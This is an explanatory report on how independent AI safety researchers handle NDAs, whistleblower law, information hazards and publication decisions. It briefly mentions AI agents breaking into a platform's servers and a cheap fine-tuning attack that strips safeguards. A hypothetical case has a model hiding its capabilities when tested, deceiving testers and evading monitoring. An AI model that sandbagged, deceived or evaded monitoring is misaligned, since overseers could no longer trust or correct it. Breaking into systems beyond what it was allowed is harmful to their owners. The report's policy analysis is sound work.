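# Confidentiality and information-sharing among independent AI safety researchers

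## Who independent researchers are and what limits their speech

Independent AI safety researchers study the dangers of artificial intelligence without working for the companies that build it. Some are academics, some belong to small non-profit organisations and some work alone. They test whether a system could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether its safeguards withstand attack, and whether it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train the most advanced ("frontier") models.

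Independent researchers often find things that others want kept private, sometimes for good reasons. Publishing a test can warn people about a faulty product, but it can also give criminals a working method, reveal a company's trade secrets, or get an employee fired for talking. Researchers therefore have to work out who may hear about a finding, which depends heavily on how they learned of it.

Independence requires more than staying off a developer's payroll. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators must be able to use their own judgement about methods and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and money. Under its definition, they also need the practical means to run and repeat a test, and some prospect of keeping those means.

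### Four positions

An outside evaluator tests a developer's models or safeguards under an agreement with that developer. A well-known example is METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. The agreement gives the evaluator access that ordinary customers don't get. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving evaluators early checkpoints (saved versions of a model, often unreleased), versions with fewer safeguards, and in several cases the model's written reasoning, which may reveal a deception that the final answers hide. In return, the evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and the company says that no payment depends on the results.

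A researcher with an ordinary user account has no such agreement. They type requests and see what any other customer could see. The only conditions are the terms of service, the standard rules a company attaches to an account.

Other researchers learn things in conversation. For example, an employee might mention over dinner that an internal test went badly and ask the researcher to keep it quiet. The researcher, here called the confidant, has not signed an agreement or seen any evidence first-hand.

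Some independent researchers are former employees of AI companies who have inside knowledge and are usually still bound by old contracts, which can be severe. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, saw OpenAI's exit agreement in May 2024. She reported that, at the time, it forbade departing staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or even to acknowledge that the NDA existed, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity.

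One person can hold several of these positions at once. A former employee might agree to evaluate the old employer's next model, keep a personal account, and still have friends who work there. Each piece of information then comes with its own conditions, and the researcher is responsible for keeping track of which conditions apply to what.

### Why access matters so much

The people who can see a risk best usually can because a developer gave them access, which the developer can withdraw. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for these companies, describes developers as engaging assessors when, and as deeply as, is most likely to produce useful results, and recommends giving them "only the minimum information necessary". After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI opened its offices to two research groups, METR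 and Redwood Research, for six days, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). METR was able to publish a report on what it found because OpenAI had chosen to invite it.

This kind of dependence can shape findings even when nobody censors them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of early audits in which the developer picked and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes veto the publication of negative results. Adan and colleagues worry that researchers who rely on a company's systems may avoid results that could jeopardize their future access. This is hard to measure because nobody can count the tests that researchers decided not to run. Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Teams that designed their own evaluations but did not control the computing power,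 data, funding and model access behind them never reached more than partial independence. The sample is small and the coding relies on public documents, but the pattern is what one would expect.

Developers do have reasons for their conditions. A model without its safeguards will answer harmful requests, so no responsible company would give one to a stranger. OpenAI argues that non-public information can't be shared without NDAs. Researchers who refuse the conditions keep more freedom to speak but may have less to report. Ziosi and colleagues cite work suggesting that tests which look only at a model's outputs miss risks that deeper access would reveal.

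### What researchers know and what restrains them

A developer's secrets are the most familiar kind of sensitive information. The U.S. Code (2021) treats information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. A training method or the abilities of an unreleased model could qualify. The owner can make the information public at any time.

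A company's permission to publish a dangerous scientific finding, such as a way of using AI to make a pathogen more harmful, does not make the finding safer. Researchers call such a finding an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm or help someone cause it.

A flaw in a released model should usually be kept secret only temporarily. If a certain phrasing defeats a chatbot's safeguards, the developer needs to know quickly, and attackers should not find out before it is fixed. Computer security researchers handle this through coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish after a repair or an agreed deadline. A personal confidence is different because breaking it mainly harms the person who confided.

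A single remark can fall into all of these categories. Suppose an employee privately tells a friend which phrasing gets a released model to explain how to grow a pathogen. The friend now knows something that is a company secret, is dangerous to spread, exposes an unrepaired flaw and was told in confidence. These reasons for silence will not all end at the same time.

This mixture makes redaction, the removal of specified information from a report before publication, hard for outsiders to judge. The removed text could be instructions for making a weapon or an embarrassing test score. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a state law on frontier AI usually known as SB 53, addresses part of the problem. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, developers may redact the safety documents that the law requires them to publish. They must describe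 the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the removed text for five years. These requirements do not apply to reports by outside evaluators.

The restraints differ mainly in who imposes them and what happens to a researcher who ignores them. Breaking a contract can bring a lawsuit or end a working relationship. Terms of service are also a kind of contract, but the company writes them alone and can enforce them by closing the account. The law applies whether or not the researcher signed anything. Under federal trade secret law, for instance, misappropriation includes acquiring a secret while having reason to know that someone obtained it by improper means. Criminal liability is narrower. The ordinary offence of trade secret theft, in the U.S. Code chapter that begins with the *Economic espionage* section, carries up to ten years in prison. It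 requires an intent to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, which fits an industrial spy much better than a researcher publishing a warning.

The law does little to enforce an informal promise of confidentiality. Researchers keep such promises out of loyalty and to protect their reputations, because people stop confiding in someone who talks. When no rule applies, researchers must rely on their own judgement about what to share, and they still need some judgement when a developer has approved the text.

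| Position | Contract | Terms of service | Law | Informal promise | Own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator | Main restraint: an NDA, often with review of the text | May apply alongside the agreement | Trade secret law | Possible, where staff share more than the agreement covers | Needed for dangerous details, even in an approved text |
| Ordinary account holder | None beyond the terms of service | Main restraint: the company can close the account | Some risk of legal threats | Usually none | Decides most questions about flaws and hazards |
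| Confidant | None | No bearing on what the employee said | Trade secret law may reach a listener who knows the source broke a duty | Main restraint | Must weigh the danger against harm to the source |
| Former employee | Main restraint: employment and exit agreements | Apply to any later testing on a personal account | Trade secret law; protection for whistleblowers is uncertain | Loyalty to former colleagues | Must separate general expertise from inside knowledge |

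Developers and legislators can also loosen these restraints through safe harbours, which are commitments or laws that protect good-faith researchers who follow stated rules. Ziosi and colleagues describe proposals for a legal safe harbour, which protects against retaliation through the courts, and a technical one, which protects against account suspension. Researchers would want both, since legal protection is of little use for continuing their work if they lose access to the system.

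### One discovery, four people

Suppose a large developer in California trains a model that notices when it is being tested and hides its capabilities. An outside evaluator sees this in the written reasoning of an unreleased checkpoint, during a test designed to provoke it. An account holder sees what looks like the same behaviour in the released version. A confidant hears from an employee that the model deceives company testers and has evaded company monitoring during everyday internal work. A former employee saw the records of all this before leaving.

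California's SB 53 lets any member of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Deception by a model qualifies only if the model uses it against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

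The evaluator can tell the developer at once, because reporting to the developer is its job, but the agreement will probably require permission to tell the public. OpenAI's published contract excerpts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential but allow disclosures that the law requires. A report to the state does not fit that exception well, because SB 53 places the duty to report on the developer and the evaluator's report would be voluntary. The result probably isn't a critical safety incident anyway, however good the evidence, because the test was designed to provoke deception. An evaluator who reports it regardless also risks retaliation, since the law gives evaluation providers no protection from it, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group.

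The U.S. Code also gives any individual immunity under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A developer breaks the law if it hides a reportable incident past California's fifteen-day deadline or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but a model's deceptive behavior does not by itself violate any obvious law. The immunity therefore looks most useful to someone who suspects a cover-up. Because it refers only to trade secret law, it is unclear whether the developer could still sue for breach of an NDA. It is sensible to consult a lawyer first, since the immunity also covers that disclosure.

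The account holder is much freer to publish, because a developer would struggle to claim as a trade secret something that any customer can observe by using the product. The developer may still object to the methods, and Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Telling the developer should be simple, since SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a way for people to contact them. A report to the state would probably fail, because this model misled a customer and the definition concerns deception of the developer. The finding itself is in greater doubt, because without the model's reasoning the account holder may be unable to tell a model that hides an ability from one that is bad at the task.

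The confidant's information comes closest to meeting the legal definition but has the weakest evidence behind it. No contract prevents the confidant from publishing it, but the confidant has made a promise and faces possible liability under trade secret law, and a detailed account might point to one of a handful of employees. Going to the developer would just as surely expose the source. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) shows that the danger to a source is real. OpenAI attributes the dismissals to mishandled information, while one of the researchers attributes them to putting safety first. The confidant could report to the state, but the report needs a date and an explanation of why the event qualifies, which a second-hand story may not supply. The Office must also review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.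 The confidant could instead test the released model and publish the results. That would give the public evidence it can check, though people inside the company may still guess where the idea came from.

Among independent researchers, former employees of AI developers know the most and have the most complicated legal obligations. They can tell the developer what it already knows without breaking secrecy, but telling the public could breach an exit agreement and disclose trade secrets. For reports to government, California's SB 53 forbids contracts that stop a "covered employee" from warning the state's Attorney General or a federal authority about catastrophic dangers. The law defines a covered employee as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the definition does not mention former employees. LawAI considers it unclear even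 which current staff qualify. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that contractors were removed from coverage during drafting.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which six senators introduced in May 2025, would settle some of this by explicitly covering former employees and independent contractors. It was still a bill in July 2026, when AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, proposed in its *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) that it cover everyone with access to a system under a written agreement. That would include outside evaluators. Read literally, it might also include account holders, since they accepted written terms, though AIWI probably did not have ordinary customers in mind. It would still not cover confidants, who never had access to any system.

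## How researchers decide whether to publish a dangerous finding

A researcher has to judge whether publishing a dangerous finding would do more good than harm when no contract or law settles it. Philosophers and AI safety researchers have argued about how to make that judgement for well over a decade, often on web forums such as LessWrong, where many in the field post their work.

### What makes a finding hazardous

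The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues ways that true information can cause harm. It defines an information hazard so broadly that even medical advances that reduce infant mortality count, since they carry some risk of overpopulation. Calling a finding an information hazard therefore doesn't settle whether to publish it, and Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist.

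Bostrom used the term "data hazard" for danger that lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard arises when a competent reader can work out the details from the general idea, or from a demonstration that the thing is possible. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because an article that points to the most promising ways to do harm saves an attacker time searching for them. A researcher who removes the dangerous details from a paper addresses the data hazard but may leave the other two.

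*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how several fields handle dangerous research, cites work suggesting that OpenAI's release of its GPT-3 language model sped up the spread of similar models. The effect may have come partly from technical insights and partly from publicity.

People on the forums shortened Bostrom's term to "infohazard" and began using it for both information that harms whoever hears it and information that endangers everyone if it spreads. The word "exfohazard" covers only the second kind. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, a forum post, defines it as information that is not dangerous for an individual to know but becomes dangerous if widely known. Its main example is an insight into making AI systems more capable.

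That example raises a different worry from the fear of criminals and terrorists. Many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend, expect disaster if companies build very powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them. They therefore see a clever training method as dangerous even in the hands of well-meaning engineers. Although researchers would normally report a hole in a chatbot's safeguards to its developer, they may regard the developer as the last party who should hear about a way to make AI more capable.

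### Weighing a single finding

In *Needed*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2020) asked her field to agree on a policy for dangerous findings, and the replies include some of the more practical thinking on the subject. Suppose a researcher discovers that a short, cheap round of extra training removes the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. Reporting this privately to the developer would not fix the copies people have already downloaded.

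Publication benefits the people who can act on the finding. Companies may reconsider how they release their next model, and governments may reconsider what they require of those companies. There is less reason to publish if a private briefing would serve them equally well, but often it would not, because a company can ignore a private briefing without harming its reputation.

The researcher has to weigh the benefits of publishing against the risk from people whom the finding would make more dangerous. An expert team with its own hardware could probably work out the method in a week, while someone with no technical skill might fail even with full instructions. The main worry is people in between, who have a motive and some ability but don't know the method. Researchers usually have to guess how many such people exist.

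Secrecy also works only until someone else makes the same discovery. One participant in Kosoy's discussion suggested that the odds of rediscovery rise with the number of people working on the problem, which favours publishing quietly over promoting a result widely. The participant added that even basic insights can be hard to find without knowing where to look, so researchers may overestimate how soon others will find them.

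*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat handled a dangerous finding. In 1939 he noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, which meant that a chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, but he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

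When the estimates are this uncertain, Wasil and colleagues point out that a researcher can publish a secret later but can't make it secret again once it is published. This favours waiting, but not indefinitely, because a warning about a model is most useful before people come to depend on the model, and the researcher can't recover the time lost by waiting.

#### Releasing part of a finding

Researchers have options between full publication and secrecy. Wasil and colleagues list several audiences narrower than the general public, including screened applicants, trusted third parties and named individuals. They also describe staged release, in which a developer releases increasingly powerful versions of a model over time. A participant in Kosoy's discussion cited OpenAI's phased release of GPT-2 as an example.

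In the case of the stripped safeguards, the researcher could publish the attack's success rate and approximate cost, and give the training examples only to other researchers who need them. Governments and companies would have nearly everything they need. Most outside scientists would be unable to check the result, and a determined attacker would still learn that the attack is possible and cheap. Partial release works best when the benefit comes from the conclusion and the danger from the details. When the finding is itself an idea, such as a better way to train models, there may be no harmless part worth publishing.

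Researchers also want credit, which normally goes to whoever publishes first. Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI companies keep sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories, which would let researchers prove later that they were first. They also propose questionnaires about catastrophic risk and a review board drawn from safety and security staff. A person working alone could fill in the questionnaire but would have to use another organization's review board.

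Another suggestion in Kosoy's discussion was that an organisation could publish a mildly worrying result under a pseudonym and never mention it, because the field produces so many papers that most attract little notice. Other participants objected that software that compares writing styles might one day identify the author, and the attempt at concealment would then draw attention to the result. They also argued that if the only people who read an obscure paper already know its author, the author could just as easily have emailed it to them.

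#### Findings that speed up AI

One reply to Kosoy proposed a test for whether to publish capability insights. It models AI progress as a race between alignment and capability, where the outcome depends on which reaches its threshold first. Every published result adds something to both, so a small contribution improves alignment's odds only if its ratio of alignment to capability is higher than that of all future research combined.

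Kosoy answered that researchers should also compare a result with their own future work. Suppose someone produces one result a year, and most are far better than average for alignment, but this year's is only slightly better than average. Although it compares well with other people's research, publishing it brings the capability threshold nearer and leaves less time for the researcher's better results to help. She also argued that if the field is heading for failure on average, a typical result is harmful rather than neutral, because it shortens the time in which luck could change the field's direction.

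Nobody can measure these ratios, so researchers can't use the model to decide what to do with a particular paper. It does show why "this helps safety" is, by itself, a weak argument for publication.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several people often hold the same dangerous information. When any of them can publish it, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about publishing. Bostrom and colleagues showed that a group in this position can make worse decisions than its individual members, even if everyone in it is careful and wants only the common good. They called this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

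Suppose that publishing a finding would do harm, that n people know of it, and that each independently has a probability p of publishing it in the mistaken belief that this would do good. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1 and n is 10, the chance that the finding is published is about 65%.

Bostrom and colleagues derived p from a fuller model, in which each person's estimate equals the true value of the release plus a random error. If the harm is as large as one standard deviation of that error, a single person wrongly publishes about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%. In the model, people rarely misjudge a plainly catastrophic release, so the unilateralist's curse mainly affects moderately harmful findings.

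#### How independent are the errors?

The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. This is doubtful for AI safety researchers, many of whom read the same forums and rely on the same few experts. The table shows how much this assumption matters when each person has a 10% chance of error. In the middle column, the group shares one judgement half of the time and its members judge independently the other half.

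| People who hold the finding | Chance that someone publishes: independent errors | Shared judgement half of the time | Always one shared judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |

Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also make a majority vote less useful as a remedy. If ten people judge independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that six or more are wrong together is roughly one in 7,000. If they all take their opinion from the same source, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, which is no better than asking one of them. The opinions of five friends from the same office are probably worth closer to one or two independent opinions.

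People also differ in how cautious they are. Suppose nine of the ten misjudge harmful releases 5% of the time and the tenth does so half of the time. The average error is a little under 10%, but the chance of publication is still 68%, and most of that chance comes from the tenth person.

#### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They described several ways to apply the principle.

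The most natural approach is for researchers to talk to one another before publishing. People who pool their evidence may come to agree, and their best joint estimate will be better than any one person's. With a dangerous finding, however, the disagreement may be about whether to share the evidence at all, and the researchers who have it may not know about one another. A researcher can get part of the benefit by describing the kind of result to a few trusted people without giving the method. Participants in Kosoy's discussion recommended that anyone in doubt talk to senior colleagues first. One of them pointed out that the decision would then depend on the organisation with the laxest standards instead of the person with the laxest standards.

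Researchers can also correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone, by requiring a larger expected benefit before they publish. Similarly, a sensible bidder in an auction bids less than her own estimate, because winning would suggest that she had guessed too high. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, when two people can each act, each should require an estimated benefit of 0.54 standard deviations instead of anything above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

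*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, calculates how strongly other researchers' silence can count against publishing a paper. Suppose ten researchers each form a private opinion of a paper, each is right three times out of four, and good and bad papers are equally common. One of them likes the paper. Her decision to publish matters only if the other nine stay silent, and if everyone follows their own opinion, their silence means all nine think the paper harmful. One of those opinions cancels hers, and the other eight make the odds 3^8, or 6,561 to 1, that she is wrong.

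So she stays silent. But if all ten reason this way, they all stay silent whatever they think, and she can no longer learn anything from the others' silence. She has to rely on her own opinion again, and the same argument applies as before.

The post's solution is for each person who likes the paper to publish it with a fixed probability. For fifteen researchers of the same accuracy, who consider wrongly publishing and wrongly withholding equally bad, that probability is about 15%. A harmful paper then gets published about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone acts on a first impression, and a good paper stays unpublished about 18% of the time. A majority vote among the same group would be wrong about 2% of the time. These figures again assume independent errors.

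Researchers seem unlikely to decide by lottery whether to publish a paper. The post cites evidence that firms bidding in federal auctions correct for the winner's curse very well. But bidders face the same problem repeatedly and see what their mistakes cost them, whereas a safety researcher may face it twice in a career and never find out whether the decision was right.

Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people who can't do such calculations, which is nearly everyone, keep their own opinions but let the group or an institution decide what to do. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, though people probably wouldn't accept it. Institutions have sometimes made these decisions. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss its safety together,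 and the pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines. A group of scientific journals later agreed to screen papers that were especially open to misuse. When an independent AI researcher posts work directly online, no editor screens it. A researcher who can't hold a vote can imagine one, and publish only if most of the others who could publish would probably agree.

#### Objections to conformity

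Many people in history have been right to ignore their colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues raised the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with the clearance to read them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, emphasizes the academics' admission that the historical record does not clearly support their principle.

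They answered that people may remember the successful rebels and forget the harmful ones. They also suggested that scholars in earlier centuries may have been so deferential that they benefited from encouragement to act alone, which need not be true of scientists who now win prizes for originality. Finally, they argued that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. This last answer is a large concession, because if the result depends on who gets a vote, a researcher can choose the voters to suit the conclusion. A poll of a developer's staff and a poll of the people living with its products could easily produce opposite results.

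In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the mathematics of the curse and asked when it matters. He argued that a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. The curse is most serious for rare but extreme dangers, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where society has built no such protection. He placed future AI in all three categories.

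Armstrong's account helps to distinguish two kinds of AI finding. Once a method for making a weapon is published, no later stage of testing can catch it, so a researcher has good reason to defer to more cautious colleagues. Evidence that a company is hiding a risk is more like Ellsberg's case. Journalists, courts and the company itself can all challenge it after publication, and the insiders best placed to vote on its release may have the strongest interest in keeping it secret.

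### Standing policies

Organisations can make some of these decisions before they have a particular result to consider. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment research groups, did so when its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in its *2018 Update* (2018) that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), most results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

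This default reverses the normal burden of proof in science, where a researcher needs a reason to withhold. It gives staff time to think before publishing, which is irreversible, and one reader of *On MIRI's new research directions* liked it because it would help researchers to focus. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. Eight years later, that data is hard to interpret because outsiders cannot judge the value of results that MIRI withheld. MIRI has also changed direction, and readers of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed its turn towards policy and public outreach. An organisation that mainly does persuasion has less research to withhold, so the default probably matters less now, whether or not MIRI formally dropped it.

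Kosoy wanted a policy that the whole field could use. She argued that individual researchers should not have to solve the problem alone. As far as she knew, organisations with internal policies neither published nor coordinated them. She started from the view that most results should be public as long as no single group could build safe advanced AI by itself, and that the pressure for secrecy would grow as some group came close to doing so. In the discussion she suggested judging a result by how far it advances a missing ingredient of powerful AI, how concrete it is and how surprising. She conceded that a list of the missing ingredients might itself be hazardous.

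One participant objected to Kosoy's proposal, saying it was unwise for alignment researchers to agree on what to withhold without consulting the wider machine-learning community. Kosoy replied that this was the very community she wanted to withhold things from. Another participant doubted that any policy could anticipate findings that matter only because they are unexpected. Participants objected less to a more modest idea, a list of trusted people willing to give advice in confidence.

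#### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

The most detailed policy came from Conjecture, an alignment research company. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the development of highly capable AI. It classifies each project as secret, private or public. Staff may discuss a secret project only with people named on a written list. They may discuss a private project with certain groups, such as the staff of another research organisation, and a public project with anyone.

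Conjecture justified the short lists with the same arithmetic behind the unilateralist's curse. If each of thirty employees has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 95% each, it is 21%, and at 90%, 4%. For a list of five people at 95% each, it is 77%.

Conjecture groups its secrets by project because employees would soon make mistakes if they had to remember the status of every technical idea. The company acknowledged that this makes harmless ideas secret when they belong to a secret project. Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and a coordinator, originally the company's head, has to justify a refusal. Even letting outsiders know that Conjecture uses a published technique to train its models faster counts as a leak, because it draws attention to the technique, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

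Before Conjecture makes a private project public, every member must consent, and then trusted people outside the company must strongly approve. This is a good defence against an optimistic member publishing too soon, but it also lets a single member block a beneficial release, a problem Bostrom and colleagues compared to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. If each of five members has an independent 10% chance of opposing a beneficial release, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. Discussion within a small team should lower that figure, but the rule still clearly favours secrecy. Conjecture acknowledged this and defended the choice by arguing that a leak could be catastrophic.

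The policy was still on Conjecture's website in August 2026, though this does not show how strictly staff follow it. An independent researcher can adopt the written list and the outside reviewers without much trouble. Enforcement is harder to copy, because Conjecture can dismiss an employee who leaks on purpose, while a loose group of collaborators can only stop working with someone who does.

#### Almost complete silence

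A more radical view on the forums is that alignment researchers should publish almost none of their ideas about AI and share them only in private with people they trust. The argument is that almost any insight into how AI works can help make it more powerful, and that the people trying to do that have far more staff and money. The outcome depends on whether alignment is solved first, so a discovery that helps both sides equally may still do harm. Labelling an idea as dangerous doesn't prevent this, because readers can use the label to find the powerful ideas. The proposal's practical weakness is that no system exists for sharing such work privately, and anyone without trusted contacts is advised to keep quiet.

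Critics of a blanket rule against publishing potentially dangerous ideas argue that it greatly overestimates the importance of most ideas. The field has more ideas than it can test, and capable researchers ignore most of what they read. They don't know which ideas work, and finding out usually takes experiments. If this is right, a speculative forum post is seldom dangerous, while a tested method with working code may be. There are exceptions, since one component of a future system can look useless until someone invents the others. It also matters who shares the idea, because a famous scientist's guess in a conference lecture will lead more people to investigate it than the same guess from a stranger. Even so, the critics seem right about most unpublished ideas, and a blanket rule would suppress a good deal of useful work to contain a few dangerous ideas.

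### Hazards learned from someone else

*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes that researchers keep a finding confidential if the person who told them about it thinks it is dangerous, even if they think it is harmless. Researchers disagree widely about where the danger from AI lies, and nobody knows who is right. If people repeat whatever seems harmless to them, either dangerous information will get out or researchers will stop confiding in anyone who disagrees with them. The second outcome would divide the field into small groups that never hear criticism.

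Taken literally, this rule would let any crank forbid any subject. In the post's example, a stranger announces in the street that nobody must ever talk about birds. The post therefore makes an exception for anything listeners already knew or later discover for themselves. Telling them a secret then makes them no more likely to spread it than they were before, which is why it is safe to confide in them.

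A commenter objected that the rule still seemed to give every worried person a veto. If Alice described her own research and Bob considered it dangerous, the listener might have to obey Bob. In reply, the post's author accepted a narrower wording, under which a listener who learns something from a person who considers it dangerous must not pass it on until the listener would have learned it some other way. Bob has no say under this wording because he told the listener nothing.

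The restated rule handles Bob's case but leaves two difficulties. The first is that listeners have to estimate when they would have made the discovery unaided, and according to the post, a hint can steer someone towards a result that then feels like their own. A second commenter noted that if you would have found the thing in a week, the duty lasts only a week, which is logical but almost impossible to apply honestly. The second difficulty is that somebody who blurts out a secret binds a listener who never agreed to keep it, and might do so on purpose to keep a critic quiet. Asking "can you keep this private?" before speaking would solve most of this second problem, because the listener could say no.

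### The case for openness

Other people find mistakes that authors miss. Wasil and colleagues list this among the main benefits of open science, along with reproducible results and faster progress. It is especially important when an author considers a finding too dangerous to share, because the author may be wrong about the danger too. A lone researcher with a supposed breakthrough often doesn't know what companies have already tried. If fear keeps the researcher from testing the idea or showing it to anyone, they will go on believing it is a breakthrough.

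Secrecy also wastes effort, because groups repeat failed experiments that others have kept hidden. Conjecture acknowledges in its policy that nearly all ideas are valuable mainly as material for other people's thinking, and it lists avoiding duplicate projects among the reasons to share. There are far fewer alignment researchers than people at the companies they worry about, so they have little time to spare for duplicate work.

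The public has its own claim to a warning, because people who use a model, or live near a laboratory that relies on one, cannot protect themselves from a risk only specialists know about. Withholding the evidence also makes a warning easier to dismiss, since a company can say that nobody outside has checked it.

Advocates of secrecy rely on Bostrom's definition, but Bostrom himself was wary of secrecy. He observed that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He also quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, and that even a military power does better in peacetime by being open. Suppressing information can also draw attention to it. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer had pieced much of it together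 from accessible sources, including an encyclopedia. A participant in Kosoy's discussion recounted that the government's lawsuit convinced many people he had got it at least partly right.

These arguments affect how a researcher should withhold a pathogen recipe, but they don't justify publishing one. Hiding the omission invites suspicion and leaves other scientists unable to judge what remains. A researcher can give up little secrecy and keep much of the benefit of peer correction by saying that something is missing, explaining why in general terms, and letting a sceptical colleague repeat the work in private.

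## Non-disclosure agreements and how outside groups keep them

Outside evaluators usually sign an NDA before testing begins, when neither side knows what the tests will show. The NDA gives the developer a say in whether findings are published, and its wording determines who can warn the public and when.

### OpenAI's published terms

In November 2025 OpenAI attached three excerpts from its agreements to its account of external testing, calling them illustrative. The clauses on confidential information and publication both call the evaluator the "Supplier", which suits a firm that sells a service. The other excerpt lists exceptions to confidentiality and refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party", so it probably comes from a different type of agreement. An evaluator who signed as a supplier therefore can't assume that those exceptions apply.

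Suppliers must keep secret whatever they learn about OpenAI's business, finances, products, technology or research while doing the work, as well as their own "work product". The excerpts don't define that phrase, but it presumably includes test results, transcripts and draft reports. An evaluator's discovery is therefore confidential as soon as the evaluator makes it, even if nobody at OpenAI knows about it yet.

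The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an evaluator may need permission to explain which rule kept something out of a report. OpenAI loosened this restriction a little by publishing the excerpts, because the duty of confidentiality does not cover information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator. It also does not cover information that the evaluator already held without restriction, or that was freely shared by someone else who had the right to share it. Evaluators must show that they already held the information, so they have good reason to save dated copies of their test methods before accepting any access.

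Suppliers may use confidential information only to perform their services for OpenAI. The publication clause loosens this restriction by letting them use their own work product for research, academic publication and education. The use must be non-commercial and must not reveal confidential information without advance written permission, and OpenAI must review and approve it in writing before "any publication or disclosure". "Disclosure" seems to cover a private briefing for an official or a draft sent to an outside reviewer, as well as published papers. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit refusals to those grounds. It also sets no deadline for an answer and offers no appeal, though the full contract might.

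The publication clause treats unreleased models, their outputs and anything a supplier discovers by using them as confidential. A model counts as unreleased if it is not public on the date the supplier proposes to publish. A supplier who examines a model in May can therefore wait until its release in July, when its outputs are no longer confidential for this reason. But the definition includes individual versions and snapshots, so results from an earlier checkpoint stay confidential even after the finished model is released.

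Before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and final launch candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Results from an early checkpoint could stay confidential after results from the launched version became publishable, although most readers would think of both as tests of GPT-5. Versions without safeguards best show what a model could do if misused, but their results could also stay confidential because developers make these versions for testing and do not normally release them.

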